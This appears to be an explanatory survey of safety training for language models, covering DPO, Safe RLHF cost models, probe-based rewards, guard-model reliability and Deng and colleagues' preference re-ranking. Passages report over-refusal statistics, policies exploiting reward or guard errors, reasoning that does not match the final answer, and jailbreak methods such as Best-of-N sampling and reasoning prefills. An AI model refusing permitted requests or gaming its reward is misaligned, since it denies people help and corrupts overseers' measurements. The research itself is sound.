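# Safety alignment of language models through preference re-ranking and reward models built on internal representations

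## How models are trained to refuse and how refusal is measured

Safety alignment is the stage of training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In pre-training, a model learns only to continue text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it will continue a question about fake identity cards with whatever plausibly follows. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers. They then use comparisons between answers, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

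The standard way to use those comparisons is to train a second language model, the reward model, to score answers, and then put the first model through a long round of optimisation against those scores. Another family of methods needs less computation. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) combined its two main ideas in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. They re-ordered existing answers instead of generating new ones, and read the safety score from the model's own internal state instead of training a separate reward model. Researchers still disagree about whether such a score measures harm or only something that usually accompanies it.

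### Preference pairs and reward models

Safety training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. These labels are relative, so a chosen answer isn't necessarily safe, nor a rejected one unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset used throughout this literature, the chosen answer is only the safer of the two. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the dataset and found that 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, "rejected" tends to mean less helpful, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. When the researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, 10,931 of 92,840 pairs remained.

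To turn pairs into scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has some underlying quality *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their qualities:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

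Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a refusal scores 1.5 and a set of forging instructions scores −0.5. The gap is 2, so the refusal is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would give the same probability because the gap is still 2. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero and no built-in threshold above which an answer counts as safe.

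To build a standard reward model, developers take a language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a linear layer that outputs a single number. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, describe this as the mainstream recipe. Fine-tuning then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

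where φ stands for the reward model's parameters, *y_w* for the chosen answer (the winner), *y_l* for the rejected one (the loser), and the average 𝔼 runs over the dataset. A pair that the model orders correctly with a gap of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss. The same gap in the wrong direction adds 2.13. The expense lies in the scale: the developer must fine-tune an entire language model, usually on a large set of human labels, before any training of the model that will face users.

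### The KL penalty and DPO

That second model is the policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. Seen as a policy, a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Reinforcement learning adjusts θ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

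The left-hand term is the average reward of the answers the policy produces. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the policy has drifted from a frozen reference policy π_ref, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets how strongly this drift is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty, the policy may collapse onto one high-scoring answer. In safety training, a stock refusal is an obvious candidate.

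Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises the objective above has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by *Z(x)* so that the total is 1. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7; with β = 0.1, by about 22,000. The ideal policy is therefore the reference policy with its own answers re-weighted, which Deng and colleagues use to justify re-ranking.

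Nobody can compute *Z(x)*, which sums over every possible answer. But the formula can run backwards, to give the reward in terms of the policy: *r* = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z(x)*. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, *Z(x)* cancels. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

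Here *u_θ(y)* = β log(π_θ(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)) is the answer's implicit reward. The fraction is the probability that the policy being trained gives the answer, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it. DPO raises the implicit reward of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so both logarithms in the loss are zero and the implied chance that the chosen answer wins is 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1 the implied chance rises only to 0.53. To reach 0.9, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, for two answers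 of 100 tokens each this requires changing each token's probability by only about a tenth, up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one. The gradient gives most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss also treats every label as certain, so it pushes the chosen answer's predicted win probability towards 1. Some later methods instead use a preference confidence, an estimated probability that the chosen answer is the safer one.

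### Whose answers the model learns from

Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers that the current policy has just produced. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs written by an earlier policy or a different model, which is off-policy data. Rafailov and colleagues intended the pairs to be sampled from the reference policy, but they expected practitioners to reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote a dataset is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch between it and that model.

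A second mismatch develops during training because the policy changes while the dataset stays fixed. If a dataset's rejected answers are all blunt instructions for wrongdoing, the policy soon stops producing such answers. But it may start giving the instructions after a disclaimer, and no pair in the dataset covers that case. This gap between the answers a method learned from and the answers the policy now gives is called distribution shift. It also affects reward models, which must score text unlike their training data.

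The direct remedy is to keep sampling from the policy as it trains. In each round of the online iterative scheme that Liu and colleagues use, the policy generates new answers, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The next round starts from the updated policy. This takes a lot of computation because answers are generated token by token, and Deng and colleagues attribute most of the computation in their online baseline to sampling.

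### Hidden states, probes and best-of-N

The scores that take less compute come from inside the model. These models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. A hidden state can depend on its own token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. The state at the start of an answer therefore reflects little beyond the prompt, while the state at the last token can carry information about the prompt and the whole answer.

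Deng and colleagues compared a score read from the last token with one read from the average over all tokens, using each to pick among answers from Llama-2-7B. On one set of harmful questions, an automatic classifier labelled 68.3% of the model's ordinary answers unsafe. Selecting by the last token lowered this to 43.4%, while selecting by the average raised it to 77.3%. The last token did better in seven of eight comparisons, and they suspect that averaging mixes in too much irrelevant information.

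A probe computes a score from a model's hidden state. The simplest kind is linear and computes *s* = **w**·**h** + *b*, where **h** is the hidden state, **w** is a vector of weights and *b* is a constant. To train it, researchers run labelled answers through the frozen model, store the hidden states, and fit **w** and *b* so that safe answers get positive scores and unsafe ones get negative scores. For Llama-2-7B, this requires learning 4,097 numbers, compared with about seven billion in a reward model of the same size. A representation-based reward uses the score from one probe, or a small combination of such scores, as the reward. Its weakness is that a probe finds whatever direction separates the two sets of examples. If the unsafe answers in the training set also happen to be longer, the probe may detect length instead of safety.

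The simplest use of any score is best-of-N, which samples N answers to a prompt and returns the one that scores highest. If each answer independently had a 30% chance of being unsafe, a perfect scorer choosing among four would return an unsafe answer only when all four were unsafe, which would happen 0.8% of the time. Real gains are smaller because some prompts produce an unsafe answer nearly every time and real scorers make mistakes. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one is harmful but still scores well.

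The same effect appears in reverse in a jailbreak attack, also called Best-of-N, that tries to trick a model out of refusing. The attack draws up to 10,000 answers per request and counts as a success if a judge model flags at least one as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked flagged answers against human labels and found that many were false alarms. In one comparison, the attack appeared to be the strongest of those tested, but it was the weakest after a correction for the judge's errors.

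### Test prompts and guard models

Tests of refusal start from a list of prompts, and Deng and colleagues use three such lists. The Anthropic red-team prompts come from a collection of 38,961 dialogues in which people tried to provoke four types of language model into harmful answers. Do-Not-Answer contains only requests that a responsible model should decline. SALAD-Bench is the broadest, with about 21,000 items in 66 categories of harm. Some of its items come from earlier benchmarks, and the rest are machine-written.

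Other papers use HarmBench, whose test set has 400 harmful requests sorted by topic and type of task, and which has become a common benchmark for comparing jailbreaks. JailbreakBench (2024) has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. SORRY-Bench organises its requests by a detailed taxonomy of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that it treats refusal as the only desirable response.

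A model that refused everything would score well on most of these benchmarks. XSTest therefore measures over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Most of its prompts are harmless but alarmingly worded, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also includes a smaller set of unsafe prompts for contrast.

At this scale, guard models then label the answers. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that Meta built on Llama 3, labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and lists the categories of harm involved. SALAD-Bench introduced MD-Judge, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs, some of them rewritten as attacks.

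Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge can differ widely on identical text. When Deng and colleagues ran the untreated Llama-2-7B on the Anthropic prompts, Llama Guard 2 labelled 32.5% of its answers unsafe and MD-Judge labelled 56.6%. On SALAD-Bench the figures were 35.2% and 68.3%. On Do-Not-Answer, Llama Guard 2 had the higher figure, 31.9% against 22.2%, so neither guard is consistently stricter. They disagree partly because they check for different things. When asked for insults to use on a person with many children, Llama-2-13B responded with abuse, which Llama Guard 2 labelled safe and MD-Judge flagged as toxic.

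### Four numbers that all go by the name of safety

Papers on safety training report at least four different quantities as evidence that a method works.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What a perfect score still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | A guard model labels the policy's own answers to harmful prompts | A policy that refuses everything or answers with nonsense |
| Ranking accuracy | A reward model or probe scores both answers of unseen pairs; the chosen one should score higher | A policy that has not improved at all |
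| Log-probability accuracy | The same count, with the policy's own log-probabilities as the scores | A harmful third answer that the policy prefers to both |
| Win rate | A judge, usually a large language model, picks the safer of two models' answers to one prompt | Two unsafe models, one slightly less so |

The unsafe rate is the measure closest to what a user would encounter, and most of the comparisons worth trusting use it. Some papers report its complement. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a "harmless ratio" based on labels from a trained cost model. The unsafe rate does not measure the quality of responses, though. In one example from Deng and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 responded to a request for a named man's credit card numbers by repeating the request word for word. Both guards correctly labelled the response safe, but it is not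 evidence of alignment.

A model can also seem safe because it doesn't know the answer to a harmful question. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer 6.4% of the time on its own and 41.3% of the time with the relevant article in its prompt. The lower rate without the article was probably due at least partly to a lack of knowledge.

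Ranking accuracy measures how well a scorer orders pairs of answers, and guessing gives 50%. It is the natural way to compare a probe with a standard reward model, and it takes little compute because the answers already exist. But those answers usually come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the test doesn't measure how the scorer handles distribution shift. The labels are also relative, so a scorer gets full credit for correctly ordering two dangerous answers.

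Log-probability accuracy deserves the most suspicion because it is easily mistaken for a test of the trained policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues use it to report the safety of their aligned models. Kumar and colleagues measured both this accuracy and the rate of harmful answers for five variants of DPO training, and the two were only loosely related in their results for Qwen3-8B. Standard DPO and a variant that phases in harder examples had nearly the same accuracy on pairs, 86.1% and 86.0%. On AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, standard DPO gave harmful answers 45.9% of the time and the phased variant 17.1%. The variant with the highest pair accuracy, 89.2%, still gave harmful answers to 36.4% of the prompts. Answer length also affects the measure. Every additional token lowers an answer's log-probability, so a short refusal can score higher than a long harmful answer simply because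 it is shorter.

A win rate is based on answers that the models actually wrote, but it depends on both the opponent and the judge. A win rate of 80% against an untrained base model may mean very little.

### How far the judges can be trusted

Raw agreement overstates how reliable judges are, because most answers in a typical test are safe and two careless judges would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*p_o* − *p_e*)/(1 − *p_e*), where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers, but kappa was only 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement.

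Judges agree fairly well with human labels on ordinary answers. The same study found a kappa of 0.86 between its main judge and one human annotator on 185 answers. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports 0.74 for final answers and 0.71 for written-out reasoning, on a sample of only 80. Its judges agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other. Kumar and colleagues tested four judges on 200 answers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. GPT-4o-mini matched the human label on 93.0% of answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91.0%, Llama Guard 2 on 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82.0%. Of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors, 13 were unsafe answers that it labelled safe.

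The figure for Llama Guard 2 matters most here because Deng and colleagues rely on this guard. It errs on roughly one answer in six, but many of these errors will cancel when it scores both models, so they don't invalidate the comparison. Still, a difference of two or three points between methods is weak evidence, especially if their answers differ in style.

Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six language models judge the same answers and computed Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that allows more than two judges. On English prompts about violence and crime, alpha for safety judgments was 0.60. On advice in regulated fields and automated decisions about people, it was −0.04, even though the judges' raw agreement was 74%. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as safe. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of these answers unsafe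 on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most discouraging results. It compared four guard and judge models, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was close to chance. The sample was deliberately hard. It included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, most of them produced under attack, and so excluded the plain refusals that any classifier gets right. The result therefore does not show how well these models measure the rate of unsafe answers in everyday use. It is fairly relevant to best-of-N and to training against a score, where the answers that matter are also ones that a scorer has already selected.

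The usual response is to add more guards. Indira Saravanan and Fraser call an answer unsafe when at least two of three guards do, which reduces the influence of any one guard's list of harms. A majority vote cannot remove errors that the guards share, though, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of request on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

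## Training separate reward models for safety

An annotator who compares a burglary guide with a refusal may call the guide more helpful and the refusal safer. If one reward model learns from both kinds of judgment, its score combines helpfulness and safety, and a policy trained on that score may refuse too often or answer requests it should refuse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) describes both failures in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on human preferences and then optimises the policy against it.

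### Separate scores for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues separated judgments of helpfulness from judgments of harm. They used the helpfulness labels to train an ordinary reward model *R* and the harm labels to train a cost model *C*, which works the same way but gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The two scores measure different things. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a related project, an answer's helpfulness score had no significant correlation with its safety label.

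A cost model needs something that Bradley-Terry scores lack, which is a meaningful zero. Safe RLHF therefore also uses a label on each answer, *s* = +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_a) - C(x,y_b)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_a\, C(x,y_a)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_b\, C(x,y_b)\big)\big]$$

Here *y_a* is the more harmful answer of the pair and *y_b* the less harmful one. The first term trains the model to give *y_a* a higher cost than *y_b*. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

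The policy must then earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold *d*, which Safe RLHF sets to zero. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this constraint into a price on harm. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the training objective, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes out in this form, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\,(C(x,y) - d)\big]$$

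Suppose a detailed harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a polite refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal 1.5, so training favours the harmful answer. With λ = 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal 2, so training favours the refusal.

Dai and colleagues adjust λ automatically during training by alternating between two updates. The first changes the policy to increase the objective, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much any one update can change the policy. The second raises λ if a moving average of recent costs is above the threshold and lowers it if the average is below.

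Safe RLHF constrains only the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still occasionally give a very harmful answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors to Safe RLHF, including RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

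Chittepu and colleagues recently tested the original method, Safe RLHF, by training Llama-3.2-3B with it. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers to 100 unseen prompts with those of the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. It judged the Safe RLHF answer less harmful on 77 prompts and more harmful on 6, and more helpful on 76 and less helpful on 16. The method improved both qualities at once, although the comparison was with a weak baseline that had only been trained to imitate example answers.

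### The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

The project's dataset has stayed in use longer than its algorithm, and several later methods train on it. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with answers from Llama-family models. The safety labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The dataset also includes 166,800 preference judgments. Some rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and others weigh the two against each other in a single choice. Deng and colleagues used a version with 83,400 pairs, which 28 annotators labelled with help from GPT-4.

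The labels on individual answers matter because most of the dataset's chosen answers are unsafe, as Kumar and colleagues found. A cost model can learn from those labels that both answers in a pair are harmful. A method that keeps only the order of the pair discards this information.

### Sampling, scoring and updating in rounds

A trained reward model can score the policy's new answers in each round of online iterative training. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), the policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the chosen and rejected answers in a new preference pair.

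*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which each round also collects new preference labels and refits the reward model on all the data so far. This keeps the reward model accurate on the policy's current answers, but someone has to supply the labels. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) also describes online data as a remedy for distribution shift, and cites Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as projects where it significantly improved the model.

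Most of the compute in online training goes to generating answers. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares training times on Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, using two H100 GPUs. The online baseline, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. With eight answers per prompt, it took 21.3 hours. The paper's method, ThinkSafe, generates answers only once, from the original model, with an added instruction to refuse the harmful prompts. A guard model removes the unsafe answers, and the policy then trains on the rest. This took 3.05 hours, including 0.45 hours to generate the answers.

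Memory use is the other main drawback. Chittepu and colleagues point out that PPO keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic, which predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. Safe RLHF adds at least a cost model. If each of these five models has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 70 gigabytes. A reward computed from hidden states could remove the need for one or more of these models. Deng and colleagues compared such a reward with a trained 7-billion-parameter reward model.

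### A statistical test before release

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost during training but doesn't verify it for the finished policy. High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method Chittepu and colleagues propose, adds a final test on prompts set aside beforehand. The finished policy answers each of these *m* prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and Student's t-test gives an upper bound on the true average cost:

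$$U = \bar{C} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here *C̄* is the average cost in the test, *s* is the standard deviation, *t* is a standard value from statistical tables, and δ is the risk of error that the developer accepts. If *U* is at or below the threshold, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model. For example, if the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and δ = 0.1, the policy passes with 4,000 test prompts, where *U* is about −0.1, but fails with 100, where *U* is about 0.45.

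The method returns an unsafe policy only when the true average cost is above the threshold but the bound is not. The bound is then below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. A policy trained to have an average cost exactly at the threshold would often fail this test, so training uses a stricter constraint that adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.

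In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the constraint. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. GPT-4 also compared HC-RLHF's answers with Safe RLHF's on the same 100 prompts as before. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, which is only weak evidence of a real difference. HC-RLHF's lead in helpfulness, 55 to 30, is stronger evidence.

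The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself, and it holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. HC-RLHF also drops Safe RLHF's two extra loss terms and trains its cost model only on how the answers in each pair are ranked. That loss does not tie a cost of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful answers, yet the main experiments use zero as the threshold.

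### A reward model that takes written rules as input

A cost model learns one definition of harm. When the rules change, developers usually collect new labels, retrain the reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) consider this too slow for rules that keep changing. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, they present the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that takes the rules as input, along with the conversation and the answer. The reward depends on the probability the model assigns to the word "safe" compared with "unsafe" as its verdict.

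CSRM was trained on existing conversations in which only the rules were changed. In some examples, an added category of forbidden content turns a safe answer into an unsafe one. In others, the same answer appears under a strict and a lenient wording of one guideline, and the model learns to rate it as safer under the lenient wording. Training required no new human labels but used existing ones, including 330,000 examples from BeaverTails and 83,000 preference pairs from Safe RLHF.

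CSRM reached an F1 score of 0.946 on CoSApien, a benchmark of specialised rule sets it had not seen in training, compared with 0.840 for Llama Guard 3. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are unsafe with the share of unsafe answers that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. On DynaBench, which tests models on human-written policies that are sometimes very long, CSRM scored 0.758 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.131. However, CSRM's base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.734 without this training, so most of CSRM's ability to apply such rules came from the base model.

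Jiang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct using CSRM's score multiplied by a helpfulness score as the reward. With online reinforcement learning, CSRM gave the best combination of safety and helpfulness in all five domains they tested, but it never gave the safest policy. Under rules written for an Arab publisher, the policy trained with CSRM scored 0.766 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness. When plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the safety reward, the scores were 0.916 and 3.80. A developer for whom one harmful answer could do serious damage might reasonably prefer the second policy.

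### Guard models and refusal phrases as rewards

Developers can also compute the reward with an existing guard model. Lee and colleagues did this for their GRPO baseline, where the safety reward is the guard's probability for "safe" divided by its combined probability for "safe" and "unsafe". A second reward is based on whether the output has the right format.

Jiang and colleagues argue that guard models make poor rewards because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so a borderline answer scores almost the same as a clearly bad one. GRPO can make this worse because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group score between 0.998 and 0.999, their tiny and probably meaningless differences produce training signals as large as those from much wider gaps.

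The results of Lee and colleagues fit this criticism. They averaged the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate on XSTest. For Qwen3-0.6B, training on the guard's probability lowered this average from 48.2% to 37.0%, while ThinkSafe, which uses the guard only as a filter, lowered it to 29.7%. Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged which test answers were harmful, which might have made ThinkSafe's result look better than it was. But when they filtered with WildGuard instead, the average was almost the same, at 29.8%. The comparison covers only one very small model, and the two methods also differ in how they obtain refusals, so it can't show that the shape of the reward caused the gap.

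In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for safety without a learned judge, using only a label for each prompt, harmful or harmless. The policy first writes out its reasoning about whether the request is safe, then answers. A program checks the answer against a list of refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". The policy receives a reward for refusing a harmful prompt and an equal penalty for refusing a harmless one. For harmless prompts, a reward model for helpfulness adds a bonus to answers better than the policy's average for that prompt.

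Fewer than 200 training steps cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to disguise harmful requests, from 67.7% to 4.6% against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The effect on other abilities varied. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose by 4.4 points for this model but fell by 8.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The safety tests also check for refusal phrases before a guard model examines the answer, so an answer that combined a refusal phrase with harmful instructions might pass.

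### Rewarding safe completions

AlphaAlign still treats refusal as the correct response to every harmful prompt, but leading developers now train for more than refusal. In August 2025 OpenAI published *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which describes the safety training behind GPT-5. Safe-completion training is based on whether the model's answer is harmful, rather than whether the request is. This matters most for dual-use questions. For example, a question about which laboratory chemicals react violently might come from a student or from somebody planning an attack. A refusal would leave the student without help, but a complete answer could help the attacker. An answer that covers safe storage without giving quantities or procedures would help the student and offer the attacker little.

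OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reason about written safety policies. It then uses reinforcement learning to penalise unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and to reward helpful answers, whether they do what the user asked or help indirectly, for instance by pointing to a safer alternative. OpenAI reports that its models became safer on dual-use prompts and much more helpful, and that their remaining failures were less severe. Part of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-5 with the earlier o3. Those models differ in much more than their safety training, so OpenAI's controlled experiments are stronger evidence.

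*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in the same direction, after researchers found that training centred on refusal can be shallow and brittle. Its method keeps the model's decision to refuse but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. A reward for such answers must separate safe from unsafe and also rank a vague hint as less harmful than complete instructions. The severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF could help train such a reward, but a check for refusal phrases can't provide that ranking.

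### Over-refusal and exploited rewards

Every reward for safety creates some pressure to refuse, because a refusal is nearly always safe. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, found over-refusal harder to prevent than harmful answers. When they added one sentence to the system prompt reminding Qwen3-8B not to answer questions that break the rules, its share of safe answers rose from 68.9% to 84.2%, but over-refusal also rose from 5.1% to 12.7%.

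One method reduces over-refusal by explicitly rewarding compliance. During reinforcement learning, the guard model Qwen3Guard evaluates each answer, and a safe answer to a harmful prompt receives 1.5 points. A safe answer to a harmless prompt that sounds alarming receives 0.5 points, plus another point if it does what the user asked, so a refusal receives only a third of the available reward. The policy can also use a tool to look up written safety rules when a request is unclear. After learning to imitate examples from a larger model, Qwen3-8B had an over-refusal rate of 15.0%, which reinforcement learning then reduced to 4.3%.

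| Study | Policy | Unsafe answers, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6% → 6.4% | 11.1% → 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% → 2.4% | 11.1% → 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1% → 0.3% | 3.7% → 6.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 34.3% → 1.1% | 6.0% → 6.0% |
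| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 31.1% → 1.0% | 5.1% → 4.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 26.2% → 1.4% | 5.9% → 5.8% |

The two studies used different prompts, so their rows aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues' figures come from one set of jailbreak prompts and one set of harmless requests, while Wang and colleagues averaged results over five sets of each. Over-refusal increased for only one of the six policies, which suggests that safety training doesn't have to make a model refuse more harmless requests. The near-perfect safety figures deserve more caution, because Wang and colleagues graded their policies with Qwen3Guard, the guard family that also supplied the reward. If a policy had learned to exploit the guard's mistakes, the grading would count those responses as safe.

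This kind of exploitation is a risk whenever a policy trains against a learned score. The policy may find answers that the reward model rates highly by mistake, and further training then makes those answers more common. The KL penalty limits how far this can go. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trains smaller reward models on its labels, so that the score the policy optimised can be compared with the gold score it was meant to improve. There is less evidence specific to safety. Jiang and colleagues saw online training on poorly calibrated rewards collapse towards refusals, but they did not deliberately test whether a policy could exploit CSRM.

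Rewards can also miss part of the output. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are usually trained with rewards for the final answer only. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often such models gave an unsafe answer after safe reasoning, or the reverse. On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, this mismatch occurred in 26.2% of responses from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and in none from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Most mismatches were safe answers after unsafe reasoning. When an attacker supplied the opening words of the reasoning, the mismatch rate for Gemma 4 8B rose from 5.8% to 37.4%.

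The hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts also differed much more just before the final answer than just before the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to rewarding only the answer, which is plausible, though the comparison doesn't isolate the reward from other differences in training. Their own method, SARA, also rewards safe reasoning, so it needs a second language model to judge that reasoning.

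## Deng et al.: re-ranking answers with a reward read from every layer

Deng and colleagues sought to avoid most of the sampling that makes online training compute-intensive. They presented their method in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025. The policy generates its answers once, before training, and the method then only re-scores them. It computes the scores from the policy's own hidden states and uses them to determine how much each pair of answers changes the policy and in which direction.

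### The re-ranking hypothesis

The method rests on the hypothesis that DPO changes the order of a policy's most likely answers much more than their content. Suppose a model without safety training often answers a question about fake identity cards with instructions, sometimes with a vague hint and occasionally with a warning. If the hypothesis is right, training makes the warning more common and the instructions rarer, but the trained model still draws on roughly the same set of answers. A developer could then get the same effect by re-ranking the original model's answers.

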